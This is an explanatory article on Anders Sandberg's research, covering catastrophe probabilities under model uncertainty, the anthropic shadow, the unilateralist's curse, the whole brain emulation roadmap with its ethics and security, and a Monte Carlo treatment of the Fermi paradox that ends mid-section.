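# Anders Sandberg on brain emulation, existential risk and humanity's long-run future

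## Sandberg's career and his methods for estimating extreme risks

Anders Sandberg (born 1972) is a Swedish computational neuroscientist and futurist who writes about technologies that could change the human condition. Much of his work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He has also worked on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain's structure and simulating it in software that reproduces the brain's function. This idea relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised and how it works, not on what it is made of.

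He came to these subjects through transhumanism, the movement to extend human lives and abilities through technology. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community that included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. He chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association from 1996 to 2000. In 2003 he received his doctorate in computer science from Stockholm University, with a thesis on neural network models of memory.

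Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg was one of his first hires. Ough describes him at a desk there in January 2006, while the University of Oxford's profile, *Anders Sandberg*, dates the FHI post from 2007, after a year at the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. These dates are fairly easy to reconcile, because the two groups shared offices and the human enhancement project he worked on at the Uehiro Centre was also FHI's first major project, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The institute closed on 16 April 2024 after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg now works at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures, part of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to unNatural Selection's *Neurotech*. Many online biographies are out of date. The Foresight Institute's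 *Anders Sandberg*, for example, still lists him at Oxford, although the same page includes a talk from 2026.

Human extinction has no past cases to count, so researchers have to estimate its probability from scientific arguments or an incomplete geological record. Decisions about such risks often rest with whoever happens to be able to act. Sandberg has co-written papers on the errors that can arise in both kinds of estimate and in these decisions.

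### Probing the Improbable

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and scientists make mistakes far more often than once in a billion arguments. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The laws of probability then give

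P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term, for a sound argument, is then just under one in a billion. The second, for a flawed one, is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. It would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

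P(not A) measures model uncertainty, the chance that the theory or calculation behind an estimate is wrong. (Risk analysts often use the phrase more narrowly, for doubts about the choice of model.) Ord and colleagues treat an argument as sound if its theory T and model M are adequate and its calculations C are correct, so that P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C). All three kinds of failure have happened. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory well enough, but their model left out the contribution of one lithium isotope, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a mix-up between imperial and metric units.

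Ord and colleagues estimate how often papers contain serious errors by starting from retractions in biomedicine. One statistical model estimates that between 1 and 10 papers per thousand would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones do. Journals fail to retract many flawed papers, so the rate of serious error is presumably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine. This makes one in a thousand a rough but not alarmist guess.

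There is much less evidence for estimating the other unknown, P(X | not A), and the result depends on it just as heavily. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the one-in-a-billion estimate only doubles. When an argument for safety fails, the reader returns to whatever she would have believed without it, and for most activities that is a very low risk. Ord and colleagues address a version of the worry that their reasoning might forbid dropping a pencil. They reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it looks just as dangerous. The method matters when somebody can describe a mechanism for disaster and the stakes are enormous.

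Extra uncertainty could lower a middling estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The authors also apply the argument to their own work. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the example still rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

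Their test case is the particle collider. Critics had feared that high-energy collisions might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as violent throughout the history of the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists used a refined version of this argument to calculate that the chance of a strange-matter disaster was at most two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their derivation had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound.

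In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed to an apparent gap in this reasoning. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues that a planet's survival may prove less than it appears to, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected bound on the risk was one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* rejects the inference behind this bound and objects to calling such a risk "reassuringly small" when the loss would include every future generation.

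For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues used the formula to work out how small the unknowns would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If the acceptable limit were 1,000 expected deaths, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no grounds for that much confidence without further work. By contrast, Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the collider's black-hole safety study, spoke at an FHI event of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

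None of this shows that the collider was dangerous. A physicist could fairly reply that most mistakes in an argument leave its conclusion true, and that 0.15% is more than enough to cover the rest. But nobody can sensibly hold 10⁻⁴⁰ as a degree of belief, because no human argument is that reliable. Ord and colleagues recommend combining independent arguments. If two arguments share no assumptions and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. They credit the black-hole study with partly doing this. Its first argument is that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, a collider's black holes could be dangerous when those from cosmic rays are not only if they shed their electric charge, which known physics suggests stable black holes could not do. If they could, any that were able to consume the Earth quickly would already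 have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

### Anthropic shadow

The cosmic-ray argument relies on past survival. Tegmark and Bostrom object that this evidence is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no one to observe them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom extend the objection to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions. Scientists estimate these risks from how often such events happened in the past. But a planet that suffered a fatal one has no scientists, so the records scientists find will contain too few of these events.

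The toy model behind this, which had already appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), has two numbers. P is the probability of a catastrophe in some period, and Q is the probability that observers (or their ancestors) come through it. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 200 planets. A hundred suffer the catastrophe and ten of those keep their observers. The other hundred have a quiet time. That leaves 110 planets with anyone on them, and on only ten of these will geologists find a catastrophe in the past. In general, survivors should assign a past catastrophe the probability

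PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

which here is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. The ratio between the two works out at (1 − P + PQ)/Q, and it grows without limit as Q shrinks. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence at all.

The formula correctly describes what survivors of a known danger will typically find, but it misleads when used to infer the danger from the record. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that people who look back over a long record and find eruptions in one period out of eleven should put the chance near one in eleven, and should not multiply by 5.5. Their survival is evidence about P, and the correction leaves it out.

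Suppose Q = 0.1 and geologists find exactly one eruption in the past eleven periods. Among planets that have kept their inhabitants, this record is about four times as likely if P = 1/2 as if P = 1/11, which is the anthropic shadow. But a planet with P = 1/2 has only a 0.14% chance of keeping its inhabitants for eleven periods, against 39% for a planet with P = 1/11, a factor of about 280 in the other direction. Together, the two factors favor P = 1/11 by roughly 70 to 1. In general, the chance of k survived eruptions and no fatal ones in n periods is proportional to Qᵏ × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Qᵏ doesn't depend on P, so it drops out, leaving the ordinary formula for a biased coin, which peaks at P = k/n.

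A defender of the anthropic shadow might say that people differ from coin-flippers because a coin-flipper lives to see either result. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who reads the same geological record and would have been alive to see the Earth sterilised. She has every reason to treat survival as evidence about the risk. The earthling knows everything she knows about the eruptions, and his evidence supports the same conclusion even though he could not have seen anything else. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar argument about a planet where each catastrophe may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. Inhabitants who still see a blue sky could copy the shadow argument step by step, although nobody's existence is at stake, and they would be just as wrong. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* makes the same objection about the Cold War, rejecting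 the idea that survivors learn nothing about nuclear risk from its peaceful end.

Thomas concedes that one point is controversial. Imagine someone who does not yet know which person she is. Learning her identity should make her favour worlds with few people, since she had a one-in-ten chance of being that person in a world of ten, but only one in a hundred in a world of a hundred. Fatal catastrophes change how many people ever live, so this reasoning could disturb ordinary inferences about their chances. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary inferences and not worry about what someone in that strange starting position should believe. That seems right, if only because the alternative would also make our estimate of a coin's bias depend on how many people its flips bring into existence, but some philosophers would choose the alternative.

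Defences of the anthropic shadow have been modest. A commenter on *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that survivors should lower their estimate of the risk because they survived, but should still suspect that their record shows too few catastrophes. Thomas accepts both claims but argues that the two effects cancel. Sandberg's history of FHI, published a few months before Thomas's paper, lists the shadow as "an important potential bias", but calls anthropic reasoning in general philosophically controversial.

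The dispute has practical consequences. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and in a simple model this supports a natural extinction rate of one in 100 million per year a million times more strongly than a rate of 7 in 100,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall made that estimate in 2019. They worried that an observation selection effect might undermine it, and tested corrections. On Thomas's analysis, no correction is needed and the reassuring figure stands. He also extends his criticism to Tegmark and Bostrom, who reported a gap in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider. If he is right, that gap, which Ord and colleagues cite as a demonstrated flaw, may not have existed. The general case for model uncertainty does not depend on this example, and it gains some support from the fact that specialists still disagree about one step of a safety argument after nearly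 two decades.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even good estimates can lead a group astray when any member can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this pattern the unilateralist's curse and give a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The outcome depended on the person most optimistic about the idea, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

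There are N actors, all of whom want only the common good. Each estimates the value of some action with a random error of their own. If the action is in fact harmful, let p be the chance that a given actor mistakenly judges it beneficial. All N of them get it right with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five actors each err with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a lone actor. With twenty, the number of countries that Bostrom and colleagues imagine as able to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air, it is 88%. The model assumes that nobody is selfish or biased. An average of the five estimates of the action's value would be better than any single one, but the action goes ahead if the highest estimate favours it, and the highest estimate gets worse as the group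 grows. Where any one member can block an action, as with a veto in the UN Security Council, the same arithmetic makes it more likely that a good action is blocked by mistake.

The formula assumes that the actors err independently. If all five rely on the same faulty study, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure falls towards 10%.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each actor should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. The obvious way is for the actors to share their evidence, but that may be impractical, or may itself be the dangerous act when the dispute is over publishing something. Otherwise, each can ask what the action is probably worth assuming everyone else has judged it a bad idea, much as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the winner usually being the one who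 overestimated most. In the paper's example, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. Actors can also keep their opinions but defer in what they do to a law, a vote, or an honest guess at how a vote would go. Molecular biologists did something like this in 1974, when they held off from recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year.

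A majority vote works very well in the five-actor case, because three or more of them would have to err together, and the chance of that is under 1%. It works badly when the action is good and most people cannot see it. If a shared prejudice leaves each of the five only a 30% chance of recognising a valuable idea, the chance that at least one carries it out is 83% when they act alone, but only 16% when they decide by majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. They also admit that it is unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm historically, since dissenters began much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats that admission as close to decisive.

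Their answers vary in strength. One is that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the others, which is plausible but hard to check. Another is that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg, but the principle is much weaker if one can choose the voters after the fact. The better answer is that earlier societies deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in a useful direction. Modern science rewards people for being first and original, so the push may now be too strong there. If so, whether to conform depends on whether a field already leans toward or away from conformity, which the formula cannot determine. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the curse is a problem only for agents who ignore what the others' inaction implies, not for rational agents as such. The original paper accepts this in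 its auction argument but doubts that real people can do the calculations.

Sandberg's FHI colleague Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs trying ideas that most people think worthless. In Armstrong's view, the curse is serious where no such safeguard exists, as with rare but extreme harms, badly regulated fields, and new technologies that regulators have not reached. Examples include leaded petrol in the 1920s and risky experiments on flu viruses, and he thought future artificial intelligence would fall into all three categories. Sandberg came to a similar position in his 2024 history of FHI. He names the principle of conformity as one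 way to counter the curse, but says it would be preferable to build institutions that can coordinate the actors.

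## Copying a brain into software: the 2008 roadmap and its ethics

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute invited experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to a two-day workshop on what whole brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They asked what it would take for software to reproduce one particular brain's activity, memories and skills, leaving aside whether the emulation would be conscious or the same person as the original. Because nobody could test the technology yet, they also listed the assumptions behind it so that experiments could show where the plan was wrong.

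### The central assumption

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outward behaviour, from emulation, which matches it by reproducing the internal processes that cause it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably produce a false one, whereas an emulation of her brain would contain the memory.

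Copying every atom is hardly practical, so the roadmap depends on scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour follows its own rules whatever the small-scale details. For example, a program that emulates an old computer tracks the bits but not the electric currents. A turbulent fluid lacks this separation, so predicting its large-scale flow requires modelling the small eddies too. In the brain, a simple rule for how strongly a synapse (the junction between two neurons) passes on signals might replace a model of all the chemistry inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level, and accept that emulation would be infeasible without it.

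Sandberg and Bostrom do not prove that there is a scale below which an emulation can leave out the brain's details. Experimenters can change an animal's decision by stimulating a single neuron, so tiny disturbances sometimes matter. The best argument that such a scale exists is that brains work despite being noisy. If an emulation's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, it will behave as the original might have behaved on another occasion. This is convincing for random errors but less so for systematic ones. A slightly wrong rule for how synapses strengthen would push the whole network in the same direction day after day.

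The plan also assumes that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. If they had an inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, the emulation should think. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that some understanding is still necessary to decide which data matter and to check whether the emulation works.

### Eleven levels of detail

Nobody knew where the cut-off lay, so Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of eleven levels that the neuroscientist John Fiala had proposed at the workshop. For most levels they estimated the memory and computing power needed to run one human brain in real time, and the first year a million dollars would buy them. They measured computing power in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second.

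| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Year, memory | FLOPS | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large functional modules | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | Brain regions and their links | 0.00003 | by 2008 | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | by 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
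| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Plus neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Plus proteins and gene expression | 10⁷ | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Plus the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 2038 | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Plus where in the cell the complexes are | 10⁹ | 2043 | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
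| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |
| 11 | Quantum states | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Two hoped for something coarser, and two suspected that parts of levels 8 and 9 would be necessary at first. The range from 4 to 6 spans a factor of ten million in computing power. At level 4, each neuron is a single point, updated a thousand times a second. Level 5 divides the brain's 10¹¹ neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing about a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates a second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. Level 6 adds a hundred chemicals in every compartment and needs about a thousand times more computing power than level 5.

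Level 4 may be too coarse, because the branches of a single neuron can do calculations of their own, and chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole networks fire. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that an emulation would need to model neuromodulators and ion channels not yet discovered in 2008, and possible that it would need to model glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. They considered quantum computation in the brain very unlikely, since by one estimate quantum states there would decay about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate.

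By the roadmap's own price formula, the dates in its supercomputer column are about seven years too early. The formula implies that a million dollars bought about 10¹³ FLOPS of supercomputing in 2008, but the column starts from 10¹⁵, roughly the power of a machine that cost $100 million. At a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, closing that gap takes about seven years. (The figure for level 4 also seems ten times too low, since 10¹⁵ connections times ten operations times a thousand updates is 10¹⁹.) Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. With the dates corrected, that still holds on the supercomputer trend, but ordinary computers would not be powerful enough until 2068.

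### From tissue to a running model

The procedure Sandberg and Bostrom thought most feasible would destroy the brain. After death, technicians would first preserve it with chemicals or by freezing. This would lose the neurons' activity at that moment, so the emulation would probably not remember the time just before death. It should keep older memories and its personality, because people have recovered after they nearly drowned in cold water and their brain activity temporarily stopped.

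Machines would then cut the brain into slices about 50 nanometres thick, and electron microscopes would photograph each slice finely enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres. The full scan would contain more than 10²¹ three-dimensional pixels. Even if only a tenth of them needed full resolution, one microscope beam reading a million pixels per second would take about 3.5 million years. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined using a thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each, which could finish in under four years.

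Next, software would align the images, trace every neuron through the stack and find its synapses. People tracing cell membranes by hand in the 2000s needed an hour or two per cubic micrometre, and a human brain contains more than 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres. The next step, which Sandberg and Bostrom called the "hardest and currently least understood", is to work out from the images how each cell and synapse behaves. The finished model would run on a computer with a simulated body and surroundings. These add little to the computing needed, but a mind without them would deteriorate, as people do within days under severe sensory deprivation.

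Sandberg and Bostrom proposed starting with worms and insects, then moving on to mice, larger mammals and finally humans. An early test would be to train an animal such as a snail, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation remembers the lesson.

### The present bottleneck

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main constraints on the field to be computing power and money for industrial-scale scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main shortage is now experimental data. Sandberg has called their report the most useful quantitative update on the roadmap he has seen, according to Schons's page for the report.

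Computer hardware is now close to what emulating a small mammal's brain would require. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain with simplified neurons needs about 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which a single modern graphics chip can supply, though the chip has only 288 gigabytes of the one or two terabytes of memory required. Mapping has also become much cheaper. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers have complete connectomes of adult fruit flies. In the mouse they have densely mapped one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain at $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct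 the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues say that better AI tracing has since brought the cost of correction down to about that of imaging.

Recording what neurons do is much harder, because the animal has to be alive. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with each cell distinguishable. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in *C. elegans*, but most are too slow to catch individual spikes. Researchers need recordings of neural activity to set a model's unknown values and check its behaviour, so the bottleneck is turning brain images into working parts of a model.

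The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Simulations can now reproduce some of its basic movements, but none comes close to a faithful emulation. Many neuroscientists conclude that wiring alone does not determine how neurons behave. The same connections can produce different activity depending on the cells' ion channels, the strengths of their synapses and the chemicals around them.

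An experiment on the fruit fly gives some support to both sides. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons from one female fly's connectome. They took the neurons' properties unchanged from an earlier model and used the network to control a simulated body. The particular wiring clearly mattered. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls, but only 18% when they shuffled which neurons connected to which while keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits.

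But a hand-written rule steered the body by comparing the smell on its two sides. The network determined only whether the body approached or avoided the smell, and how strongly. In tests without the body, only seven of fifteen known pathways met the criteria set in advance. One pathway for escape failed because the real neurons are joined partly by electrical contacts, which the connectome does not include. Any odour activated about 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's smell-learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. The experimenters lowered this by reducing one class of synapses to 15% of its strength, an adjustment that nothing in the wiring diagram indicated.

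Training can hide such gaps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly whose controller has the connectome built into its architecture. If any part of such a system has been trained to walk, good walking would not show that the wiring is responsible. Minnick and colleagues cite a case in which a trained decoder made a fly's body walk like a fly using a worm's connectome.

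Sandberg and Bostrom recognized that a scan would have to capture more than wiring. They noted that some synapses are "silent" but look the same as active ones under an electron microscope, so a scan would also have to detect certain receptor molecules. Newer methods make this more plausible. Expansion microscopy, for example, swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and keeps the labels that identify proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then use it for larger brains. This approach seems right in principle, but nobody has yet shown that what is learned from a fly's neurons will apply to a mouse's.

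*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a bee's, could arrive within the decade for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Emulation of a human brain is probably still a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

### Sandberg's forecast

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg tried to replace single dates with probabilities. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's program picked a required level of detail, usually near level 5, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It drew a future price curve for computing, based on historical data and allowing for progress to level off. It then drew a date within 30 years for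 serious scanning research to start, a time for scanning to succeed (typically about a decade) and a much more uncertain time for the neuroscience. Emulation arrived once the computing was affordable and both the scanning and the neuroscience were ready.

Among the simulation runs in which emulation arrived, half had it by 2064, and the middle half of arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became good enough. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

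These figures depend heavily on the inputs. An earlier version used different price data and gave a median of 2059, with neuroscience as the usual bottleneck and half the runs never succeeding. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the earlier model had computing costs approaching a permanent floor by about 2040. Alstott (2014) points out in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most emulation forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies required, and that one of the others could be the slowest to develop. Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and it is more useful for showing how those guesses interact than for predicting dates.

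How much warning society gets depends heavily on which technology arrives last. If it is sufficiently powerful computers, there will be plenty of warning, because emulated mice will run years before anyone can afford an emulated human. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough may be sudden, and computers may already be powerful enough to run huge numbers of copies. In a quarter of the runs limited by scanning or neuroscience, a million dollars would pay for billions of emulations from the start. The shortage of data that Zanichelli and colleagues describe suggests that neuroscience will come last, although having to emulate flies and mice first should still give some notice.

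### The ethics of emulated minds

An accurate emulation of a mouse would react to injury as a mouse does. It could also feel pain if functionalism is right, but otherwise it might only simulate pain, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Observing the emulation would not show whether it felt pain, because both views predict the same behaviour.

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain. He proposes that, when in doubt, researchers should assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. If they are wrong, they waste some effort caring for a program that feels nothing, but if they wrongly assume it can't feel, they could end up torturing it.

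For experimenters, this means treating an emulated mouse like a laboratory mouse. They would have to justify any suffering, minimise it and provide pain relief. Relief could be better than in a real animal, since a programmer can silence the pain signals without side effects. But researchers can do this only if they know which circuits produce suffering, and a faulty emulation might be in distress in ways they don't recognise.

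Virtual animals could replace live ones in medical tests, but they lose some of this advantage if they need the same protection under the rule. It is also unclear how accurate a copy must be before the rule applies. The simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues can learn to avoid a smell, but its neurons are crude. People also disagree about whether real flies feel anything, so a rule based on the original animal offers little help in this case.

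Emulating humans raises more immediate problems. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that an emulation without its own spinal cord might be practically paralysed for months of subjective time while it adapted to a generic one. The original person could agree to this in advance, but the copy would live through it, and the computer's owner could pause, duplicate or delete that copy at will. The publisher's announcement *Can software suffer?* also quotes Sandberg as saying that early work on the economics suggests emulations could be "a massively disruptive force".

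### Security and the race with AI

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), which Sandberg wrote with the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, argues that the answer depends mainly on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Making the research public would probably make emulation safer if computers are secure, but could make things worse if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open science and open-source software. Their case is weaker if neuroscience is the last of the required technologies to mature, because a stolen copy of a person could then run cheaply almost anywhere.

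AI may make much of this planning obsolete. Sandberg and Bostrom recognized in 2008 that human-level AI could arrive first and remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation. Sandberg's 2014 figures imply that emulation is very unlikely to come first if superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work) arrives before 2040.

People hope emulation could make advanced AI safer in two main ways. Emulations of trustworthy people could supply large amounts of reliable human thinking at a critical time, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines. Or engineers could build AI on the brain's own architecture, which might make it easier to align with human values. The first approach needs complete human emulations, so it probably comes too late. The second might need only partial results, but Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out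 that an efficient model of the brain's circuits and learning rules could also help people build AI. An unfinished emulation project might therefore speed up AI development.

AI could also speed up emulation, as they expected, and it already traces neurons much faster than people can. But recordings from living brains are now the scarcest input, and making them still requires animals, instruments and laboratory time.

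## The empty sky and the physical limits of civilization

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked of extraterrestrials, "Where are they?" He was talking with colleagues at Los Alamos. The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, and the Earth is younger than most planets of its kind. If even a small fraction of those planets produced intelligent life that could travel or send signals, astronomers should have found some trace of it by now. Their failure to find any is known as the Fermi paradox. It bears on existential risk because one possible explanation is that civilizations tend to destroy themselves.

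Discussions of the paradox usually start from an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961. It estimates N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy that astronomers could detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets per star with planets. Life appears on a fraction fl of the habitable planets, and intelligence on a fraction fi of those with life. A fraction fc of intelligent species become detectable, and they stay detectable for L years on average.

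### Dissolving the Fermi Paradox

People normally put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this creates the paradox by treating very uncertain numbers as if they were known exactly.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. If each is set to its best guess of 0.1, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies are empty, because the product becomes tiny when several factors are fairly low at once. The average is still 100 civilizations, but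 a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up, and the median is only about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then tried this on the real equation. Published estimates of N ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% were above 100. They drew a value for each factor at random from the published estimates of that factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The median N was 100, but N fell below 1 in 30% of draws, which they treat as the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy. In 10% it fell below 10⁻¹⁰, their threshold for being alone in the observable universe. Mixing estimates at random can count the same obstacle twice or miss it altogether, because researchers disagree about whether some requirements belong under "habitable" or under "life appears".

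Their second method uses their own judgment of the science, and most of the uncertainty is about how life begins. They write fl = 1 − e^(−λVt), where λ is the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable chemicals, V is that volume and t is the time available. The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, the volume by at least twenty, and the rate by far more. As an illustration, they point out that a protein searching at random for its folded shape would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because they evolved to, but the chemistry before life had not been shaped by evolution, though some unknown process may have done the same job. They chose a bell curve for the logarithm of λVt, with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N is then 27 million and the median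 0.32. They get a 52% probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that it is alone in the observable universe.

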